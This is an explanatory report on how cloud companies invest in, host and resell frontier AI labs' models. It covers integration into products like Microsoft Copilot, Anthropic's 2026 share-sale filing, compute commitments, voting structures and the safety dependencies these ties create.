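# Cloud company investment in AI labs and the use of their models in workplace software

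## Cloud companies, AI labs and the products built on their models

Office software increasingly contains artificial intelligence (AI) that its seller did not make. Before September 2025, Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, ran on OpenAI's GPT models and Microsoft's own technology. That month, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models, GeekWire reported. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), which run very large data centres and rent out capacity in them. These hyperscalers also own shares in the labs, sell the labs' models to other businesses and use the models in their own software.

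Microsoft is an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into its own product, when it uses Anthropic's Claude in Copilot. Copilot is then a downstream product, one that works by calling another company's model. The buyer signs a contract only with Microsoft and sees only Microsoft's brand, but whether Copilot refuses a dangerous request or keeps working can depend on Anthropic's decisions.

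### What a model is and what it costs

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to predict what text should follow the text it has received. In training, computers process enormous amounts of writing and gradually adjust the weights until the predictions improve. Further training shapes how the model answers people and what it refuses. The lab pays for all this training before the model has any customers. Running the finished model to answer someone is called inference, and the lab pays for that each time someone makes a request.

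The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Such runs are a small part of what labs spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing in 2025 cost $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, a total of about one and a half times its revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch calls this estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports of the company's accounts.

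Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has since reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The same source estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, which a lab with $4.5 billion of revenue could not have paid from that revenue. But Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, drawing on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares, that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. A lab in that position needs a hyperscaler's cash less than it did, but it still needs the buildings, electricity and chips.

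Most businesses that use a frontier model do so over the internet and never hold a copy of it. Their software sends text to an address, called an endpoint, and a model in a data centre sends back an answer. For instance, customers who use another lab's model through Google Cloud send their requests to Google's endpoints and have no servers to manage. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their files and run them without further help from the maker. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* lists two open-weight models from OpenAI, the larger of which runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

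### One request, from the spreadsheet and back

Someone in a finance department might open a spreadsheet and ask the built-in assistant why two quarterly totals don't match. The employer's administrators control this first step by deciding who has the assistant and which files it can open.

The integrator controls the next step. Its software collects the relevant spreadsheet cells, adds standing instructions that the employee never sees, and chooses a model to receive the combined text, called the prompt. Two employees with the same question may reach different labs' models without noticing.

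The prompt then goes to a cloud, often through a cloud marketplace, a hyperscaler's service through which customers buy models from several labs, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry. The hyperscaler checks the caller's credentials and meters the use. Amazon also offers encryption, activity logs and "guardrails", which are filters that the customer can apply (Amazon, 2026). Where the data goes next depends on the deal. When a customer runs OpenAI's coding tool on Bedrock, Bedrock processes all the customer's data, according to OpenAI (2026). Under other arrangements, the lab receives the prompt and acts as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on behalf of the company the customer signed with. Some customers then ask for zero data retention, an agreement that the lab keeps no copy of prompts or answers once a request is done.

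When a request reaches the model, the lab's training largely determines how the model tends to answer and what it refuses. A safety classifier, a separate program that reads prompts and answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones, usually runs alongside the model. The lab, the hyperscaler, the integrator, or more than one of them may run it. If the classifier blocks the request, or the model is down, a fallback model may handle the request instead. That model may come from a different company and refuse different requests.

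The answer returns by the same route, and the integrator's software turns it into a formula or a comment in the sheet. *Microsoft and Anthropic Form Alliance* describes Microsoft's agent mode in Excel as able to build, edit and evaluate spreadsheets with Claude. In this mode, the exchange may repeat many times. When the model outputs a request for another sheet, the integrator's software fetches it and sends a new prompt. The employee sees one result and decides whether to keep it.

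### Shareholder, landlord, reseller, competitor

A hyperscaler can stand in four relations to the same lab, and usually stands in several at once.

A cloud company that owns shares in an AI lab gains when the lab's value rises, but it does not necessarily gain influence over how the lab is run. When Amazon took a minority stake in Anthropic in 2023, Anthropic said its governance was unchanged. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A cloud company could not use these shares to vote to keep a particular model on sale. Anthropic's founders are to have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board.

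The cloud company rents computers to the lab. The lab usually signs a compute commitment, a contract to spend a stated sum on the provider's computing power over a stated period. The tie can be technical as well as financial. In its 2023 announcement, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, Anthropic agreed to train and run models on Amazon's own chips and to help develop future ones. Software tuned to one provider's hardware takes work to move to another's.

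Cloud companies' role as resellers has grown fastest. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The 48 per cent includes money that Anthropic does not keep, because the cloud company takes a share of each sale. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a selling cost. Customers have a practical reason to buy this way, since many have already promised Amazon a certain amount of cloud spending and what they pay for OpenAI's models on Bedrock counts towards it.

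The large cloud companies also compete with the AI labs they invest in. Google trains Gemini, and Amazon sells its own models on Bedrock alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Terms from October 2025, as summarised by Information Age, allow Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches experts across most fields) alone or with partners other than OpenAI.

A cloud company that invests in an AI lab may also resell the lab's models and compete with them, and these roles give it conflicting interests. As a shareholder, it profits from the lab's sales anywhere. As a reseller, it profits only from sales through its own marketplace, and as a competitor, it profits when customers choose something else. Its investment is therefore weak evidence that it will keep the lab's model in its products when doing so becomes inconvenient, and it has good reason to keep a replacement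 ready.

### From exclusive partners to several clouds

The pattern began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) explained that its research needed a great deal of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would have meant changing its focus. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for bringing the technology to market. OpenAI also agreed to move its existing services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2019). The two companies extended the arrangement in 2021 and again in early 2023, weeks after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

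Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic in 2023. Early that year Google paid $300 million for a reported 10 per cent stake and became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", according to *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF* (Meyer, 2023). In September Amazon promised up to $4 billion and became the "primary" provider. The announcement described Amazon's chips as working "in addition to existing solutions", and Futuriom's *Amazon Will Invest Up to $4 Billion in Anthropic* (2023) noted at the time that nothing in the announcement pointed to exclusivity. Some later accounts nevertheless say that Anthropic agreed to train only on Amazon's machines.

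OpenAI's exclusive relationship with Microsoft weakened in stages. The October 2025 terms let OpenAI contract with other cloud companies and develop some products with third parties. The next month, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which committed to buying capacity on Azure. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that AI developers and cloud providers were forming close ties while competing with each other. Claude went on sale in Microsoft's Foundry, and Anthropic could describe it as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

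Developers had to go through Azure for most OpenAI services until 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) published an amended agreement that lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026), so the amendment partly reflected existing arrangements. Amazon announced OpenAI's models on Bedrock the next day (Axios, *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*, 2026), and by September it was selling GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, there. Oracle also offers Google's Gemini models through its cloud in Frankfurt, Hyderabad and Osaka (Oracle, *New Regions for Google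 Gemini 2.5 in OCI Generative AI*, 2026).

A customer can now choose the cloud and the model more or less separately, which protects it if one cloud fails but not if something happens to the lab. When three clouds all sell Claude, a decision by Anthropic, or a government order against it, could make Claude unavailable on all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent suppliers at once.

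### Safety dependency

A product has a safety dependency when its safety or continued operation depends on something another company or a government controls. The dependency takes three forms: the model may be withdrawn, it may change, or someone else may run its safeguards.

Most model withdrawals are routine. In April 2026 Google Cloud (2026) set 16 October as the retirement date for three Gemini 2.5 models on its platform, which Oracle had brought to new regions in January. Months of notice give an integrator time to test a successor. If the lab, the cloud company or a government cuts off access overnight, the integrator must either stop the service or move its users to a fallback model that may not have been tested for the job. The loss directly affects safety if the model was doing protective work, such as screening messages for threats.

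Between April and September 2026, the newest OpenAI model on Bedrock went from the GPT-5.5 generation to GPT-5.6 and then to GPT-6 Astra. An integrator that had tuned its instructions and filters to one model had to retest them on the next or trust that they still worked. A lab can also adjust a safety classifier without changing the model's name, and the integrator may learn of it only when customers complain about refusals or something harmful gets through.

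A security team and an ordinary business customer can both use GPT-5.6 Sol through Amazon but have different safeguards. The model went on general sale on Bedrock in July 2026. In August, Amazon began offering the same model to eligible customers as Daybreak Blue, with safeguards "calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work". Amazon says that nobody can access Daybreak customers' prompts or outputs. This protects confidentiality, but it also means that no human reviewer can go back over a suspicious exchange, so any screening has to happen automatically as the request is processed.

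### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has gathered evidence on these dependencies systematically, so it has to come from records made for other purposes. Filings and contracts show who has paid whom and for which rights, though only as far as the companies disclose it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen ties, only four of which are named in both sides' documents. Product documents set out what a seller promises. Surveys and service records indicate how many firms rely on one lab and how often its service fails. Experiments test what happens when one model replaces another, generally on tasks simpler than a company's real work.

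Much of the evidence comes from case reports, because a dependency is hard to see while the service runs and no company will cut off a working model for all its customers to see what breaks. Government actions in 2026 came close to such a test. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government work. In June an export order shut off Anthropic's model Fable 5. The US Commerce Department can also restrict a single lab's exports without affecting its rivals by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These cases can show whether a product failed or survived, and how, but they are a poor guide to how often either will happen because they are few and each had its own politics.

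## What contracts and filings show about the money and the control it buys

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe the contracts its business depends on in a registration statement, Form S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it three times before the sale. That filing and the quarterly reports of Amazon and Microsoft are the best public record of the money passing between cloud companies and AI labs. Less is public about OpenAI, and most of it comes from announcements.

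Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97.

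### The main deals

The table below lists the main investments in Anthropic and OpenAI and what each lab has promised to spend with the investor. Sean (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*) took Anthropic's minimum payments from the amendment of 2 November. Zinner (2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*) examined the financing terms in the October filing. The OpenAI figures come from the companies' announcements, except for Microsoft's $13 billion, which comes from its quarterly report for September 2025.

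| Investor and lab | Money invested or promised | What the investor holds | What the lab must spend with the investor | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | $18 billion by 30 June 2026; up to $15 billion more | Convertible notes and non-voting shares | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | About $10 billion under a March 2026 agreement; $10 billion at the share sale; more on request | Non-voting shares | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
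| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion (November 2025); more at the share sale | Shares, the latest of them non-voting | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025); $10 billion at the share sale | Shares, the latest of them non-voting | No cloud contract; Nvidia sells chips to the clouds | – |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13 billion | About 27 per cent of the company | $250 billion | No period announced |
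| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, $15 billion of it at once | Shares | $38 billion, plus a later $100 billion | Seven years; eight years for the addition |

Amazon first invested in Anthropic by lending it $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. According to EconoTimes, citing Amazon's quarterly report, it added $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026. Owners of preferred shares are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the IPO price of $83, each dollar lent at the lower conversion price was worth nearly $40 in shares. Amazon exchanged only some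 of its notes at the IPO, which left it with 14.7 per cent of Anthropic. If it exchanged the rest, it would own 23.8 per cent.

Amazon's other $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches certain milestones. Accounts differ on who meets these milestones. Zinner writes that Anthropic does. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report, Cape Fear Advisors writes that Amazon meets them by delivering capacity. If the second account is right, a delay in Amazon's building work would deprive Anthropic of both the computers and the cash. The $15 billion facility expires thirty months after the listing, in May 2029.

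The press reported a larger pledge from Google than the filing shows. Fortune (2026) reported up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Zinner found $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the contracts attached to the filing, reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. The accounts differ on the total, but in each of them Google can withhold a large part of the money if Anthropic's sales disappoint. Anthropic had drawn none of the requestable money by 30 June. Google's $10 billion purchase at the share sale then reduced the amount Anthropic can still request by up to $10 billion.

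When Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure. The minimum in the filing is 50% higher. A year later, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more shares at the public sale, along with Google and the chip and equipment suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners. The seven suppliers paid $26 billion in total. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this purchase with Amazon's notes. Because the seven had promised to spend a fixed dollar amount, they received 38 million fewer shares at $83 each than they would have at $74, the middle of the expected range. Amazon had a claim on a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, so the higher price made its claim worth $16.6 billion more. Of all Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon has by far the most to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

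OpenAI reorganised its for-profit company in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27 per cent, which the two companies valued at roughly $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right to match other companies' offers to supply OpenAI with computing. The April 2026 amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and its revenue-share payments to OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Amazon had become an OpenAI investor in February 2026, putting in $15 billion at once and agreeing to invest another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon.

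### Following Amazon's money round the loop

Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. Anthropic earns some of what it pays by selling Claude to Amazon's cloud customers. Critics of the AI boom call this circular, though how circular it is depends on how much money moves at each step.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June 2026. Anthropic owes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at least $110 billion, about six times that amount. Spread evenly over ten years, the minimum is $11 billion a year, so Amazon's investment to that date would cover about twenty months. If Anthropic also drew all of the remaining $15 billion available from Amazon, Amazon would have supplied 30 per cent of the minimum, and the other $77 billion would have to come from customers or other investors.

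Microsoft's $5 billion investment in Anthropic equals 11 per cent of the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend on Azure, and its $13 billion investment in OpenAI equals about 5 per cent of what OpenAI promised to spend there. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion it has agreed to invest in OpenAI, it will have covered 36 per cent of OpenAI's two contracts with AWS, the largest share in any of these deals.

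Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the 48 per cent that came through cloud marketplaces was about $7.8 billion. That figure covers all the clouds, so only part of it passed through Amazon, and that part was customers' money rather than Amazon's own. A bank that pays for Claude on Bedrock, for example, brings in new money. But Amazon also buys Claude for its own use or products, as Zinner notes, and those purchases can return an investor's money directly to the lab as revenue.

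Amazon also held $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes, which are loans to Anthropic that can turn into shares. These had not done so because converting them would have put Amazon over its ownership limit. Anthropic can repay such notes in cash when they fall due, but Amazon may instead choose to keep money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, which is known as set-off. This puts Amazon in a better position than an ordinary lender, which would have to wait for Anthropic to pay.

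Some of the largest sums involve no cash. When Anthropic's value rises, Amazon records a gain on its stake. In one quarter of 2026, that gain exceeded what Amazon earned from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The same rise in value adds to Anthropic's reported loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes and similar claims on its shares. Its operating loss, which is much closer to the amount by which its spending exceeded its income, was $693 million. Amazon's gain and Anthropic's net loss are therefore poor measures of how much Amazon has received from the lab and how much the lab has spent.

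### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic keeps only part of the $7.8 billion. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20. The lab has $80 left whether it reports gross revenue, with $100 of sales and $20 of costs, or net revenue, with $80 of sales.

Anthropic reports gross revenue, while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The choice depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, the party that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, or an agent for someone else. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business could reach different answers. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, so for accounting purposes it takes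 responsibility for delivering a service that the customer may have bought from Amazon or Google. This does not settle who would be liable if the service did harm.

An unnamed person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. For the first half of 2026, that would be $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion. Since marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of revenue, the cloud companies would be keeping roughly 12 to 21 cents of each dollar they collected. These figures rest on one anonymous estimate, so they indicate only the rough scale. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 per cent of its revenue in the same six months, or about $9 billion. The cloud companies did not receive all of that, but they very probably take in far more from renting computing to Anthropic than from reselling its models.

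The accounting matters less for comparing the two labs. In September 2026, Anthropic was on track for more than $65 billion in annualised revenue and OpenAI for more than $40 billion. Axios calculated that Anthropic would still lead by $19 billion to $21 billion if its revenue were counted on a net basis.

### Why the published totals differ

Reports of what Anthropic has promised to spend range from $269 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they count different things. Forlini (2026) gave a figure in the middle of that range in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, published on the day of the first filing. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reached roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The highest figure comes from the 10 November amendment and appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

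| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $269 billion | Rijo, 26 October | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the first filing |
| $276.2 billion | Sean, 2 November amendment | The same three minimums, after Google's rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of deals with various providers, plus an estimate for capacity on Google's chips |
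| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | An outside estimate, made while the totals in Anthropic's table were still blank |
| $895.4 billion | Sean, 2 November amendment | All the computing and infrastructure that Anthropic had signed for |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, 10 November amendment | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

The last figure is the best single measure of Anthropic's spending commitments, but the company could end up paying more or less. Anthropic's table excludes the extra capacity it has agreed to buy on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Anthropic estimates that this capacity will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

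Some contracts allow an early exit. Anthropic signed two agreements with SpaceX, which also develops AI models, for computing on Nvidia chips into 2029. Anthropic would pay $120.5 billion if both ran to full term, but either company can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods finish, in January and March 2027. But Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum payment whether or not it uses their machines. It can leave those contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it may also cancel any Azure capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

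An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements as the minimum in the filing, so did not treat the filing as a correction of the report.

### Who can vote

Amazon and Google ordinarily cannot vote their shares in Anthropic, although they together own about 28.4 per cent of the company, according to projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price.

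Anthropic has five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which earn the same money as Class A shares but carry no votes. If Amazon or Google sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it becomes a Class A share and gains a vote.

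Even Class A shareholders have little voting power. The seven founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote comes from a single Class F share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

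The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board through the one Class T share. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz argues that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees, who hold a class of shares with votes on a few matters, side with them. If he is right, the Trust would protect Anthropic's safety policies much better against outside shareholders than against the founders.

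Anthropic's contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent. But each investor can waive its own cap, and Amazon appears to have done so, since it owns 14.7 per cent. The caps therefore give Anthropic little protection, far less than the voting arrangements do.

Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company, but this stake does not let it choose the board. The company's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors.

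An integrator such as Microsoft therefore has no remedy as a shareholder if Anthropic withdraws a model or makes its classifier stricter. It can rely only on whatever its commercial contracts provide or on its position as a supplier.

### The landlord's leverage

A cloud company with no votes may still control computing capacity that Anthropic needs. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements. A cloud provider can see roughly when a customer is preparing a large training run, because the customer has to book the machines.

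Anthropic's commitment to minimum payments is firmer than its supplier's commitment to a delivery schedule. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was arriving late. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers, but it would still be without the computers. In a shortage, a lab that has waited a year for a data centre may tolerate a lot from the company building it.

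SpaceX has the clearest leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering its capacity in December 2026, and will then pay it about $3.1 billion a month. That is close to Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure bill in the third quarter, which averaged $3.3 billion a month. SpaceX could have withdrawn capacity on that scale by the middle of 2027 just by giving notice under the contracts.

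Anthropic also has some leverage over its suppliers. Its $110 billion commitment makes up about 19 per cent of AWS's backlog, the work that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered. Amazon would be reluctant to lose a customer that large, especially one in which it owns shares. Anthropic has also spent years on software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If one supplier becomes difficult to deal with, Anthropic can shift some of its work to another that has room.

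Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud companies it competes with, but its plan will leave it with a large debt to a supplier. Under the plan, called Anthropic Direct, other companies will find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The chipmaker Broadcom will lease equipment to Anthropic and lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent, at 9 per cent interest that is added to the debt rather than paid in cash.

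These terms give suppliers the most influence over capacity that Anthropic does not have yet. Amazon cannot easily end its existing contract over a safety policy it dislikes, but it can be slow or generous in negotiating the next one.

### What the competition authorities examined

Two competition authorities have examined nonpublic information about these partnerships. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

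The staff found that the investors had obtained shares and rights to part of the labs' revenue. They had also obtained certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which varied by deal. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff worried that such terms could make it costly for a lab to change cloud providers and could limit other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers. They also worried that the investors received technical and commercial information that nobody else could get. The study examined risks but did not measure whether competition had suffered, and it predates the 2026 contracts.

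Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the narrower question of whether the investors had gained enough influence for the deals to count as mergers under British law. To qualify, an investor must have at least "material influence" over the target company's policy, and either the target or the market share must be large enough. The CMA applied that test to each partnership after collecting evidence from the companies and inviting comments from others.

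In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's turnover in Britain was not above £70 million and the companies' share of supply was too small. Two months later it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to control OpenAI's policy, so there was no new merger to investigate.

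The CMA did not assess whether these partnerships harm competition. Its Amazon decision also quickly became dated, as Anthropic's worldwide revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to more than forty times that in the first half of 2026. The Microsoft decision is the most informative about control, because officials who could question the companies concluded that an investor without a majority could still influence a lab's policy.

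Filings would not show a cloud company influencing a lab's safety decision. Securities law requires a company to disclose important contracts and risks, and Anthropic's long list of risks includes politics and its own reputation, but the law does not require a record of every conversation. If a cloud executive calls a lab to complain that a safety classifier is driving customers away, and the lab loosens it, the contract will not change. Companies may also leave commercially sensitive terms out of the contracts they publish. So the absence of any such episode from Anthropic's S-1 is very weak evidence that none has happened.

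An investor might equally press a lab for more caution, because a dangerous model could harm the investor's own customers. Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Better evidence of pressure in either direction would have to come from the people involved, or from internal messages that a court or regulator obtained.

### Is the financing circular?

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was concerned that trouble in one part of the system would spread more easily to others. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, so the risk extends to people who own no shares in AI labs.

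The usual reply is that a frontier lab had no other way to pay for training. This is convincing for the early years. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, and Amazon promised it almost a hundred times as much that year, $4 billion. An ordinary lender would have had little reason to finance a lab whose computing cost more than it earned. A cloud company could accept the risk because much of the money would come back to it as payment for computing.

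By 2026 the reply had become weaker, at least for Anthropic. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. Amazon and Google had supplied at least $28 billion of the money raised, or a fifth. If Microsoft and Nvidia had by then paid everything they promised in 2025, the four companies had supplied about 30 per cent. Most of Anthropic's capital therefore came from investors who do not rent computers to it or make its chips, and the public sale then brought in tens of billions more. Anthropic still needs the cloud companies' data centres, but it can rent them without selling those companies any shares.

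So the word "circular" accurately describes the path of the money but exaggerates how much of it circulates. The worry about concentration is better founded. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Amazon would face losses at once on its stake, its Bedrock commissions and a contract that makes up almost a fifth of its cloud backlog. Google and Microsoft would face the same kinds of losses. They would have a legal claim to the minimum payments, but that claim would be worth less than its face value if Anthropic were in financial trouble.

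Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills stay fixed. Its obligations due in the year from 30 September 2026 come to $70.7 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, which would make about $68 billion over a full year. Anthropic also has $131.9 billion in cash and investments, which gives it plenty of time to increase revenue. But the filing schedules $451.6 billion of obligations before the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year after the first year. To cover those payments, even without staff costs, revenue must grow by about 70 per cent from its third-quarter rate.

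Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue was still rising, but the company had bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice.

Fixed bills of this size could affect safety even if no investor intervenes. A safeguard that makes a model slower, refuses more requests or keeps customers' data for inspection may cost sales, and Anthropic owes the same rent either way. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Fable among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter. The founders have the votes to accept such a loss, and the Trust exists partly to support them if they do. How often they can afford it will depend on their customers, who are free to buy from other companies.

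## What Microsoft's documents show about Claude in Copilot

Microsoft sells computing to Anthropic and buys Claude from it for Copilot. Microsoft's blog posts, support pages and notices to administrators show which parts of Copilot use Claude, whose contract terms apply and where the data goes. Microsoft updates these pages as the product changes, so two accurate press reports from the same month can contradict each other.

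### From an option to the default

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot on 24 September 2025 in two products, and a customer's administrator had to allow either use. It offered Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, an agent that writes long reports from the web and a company's own files, and both Opus 4.1 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents (Microsoft, 2025).

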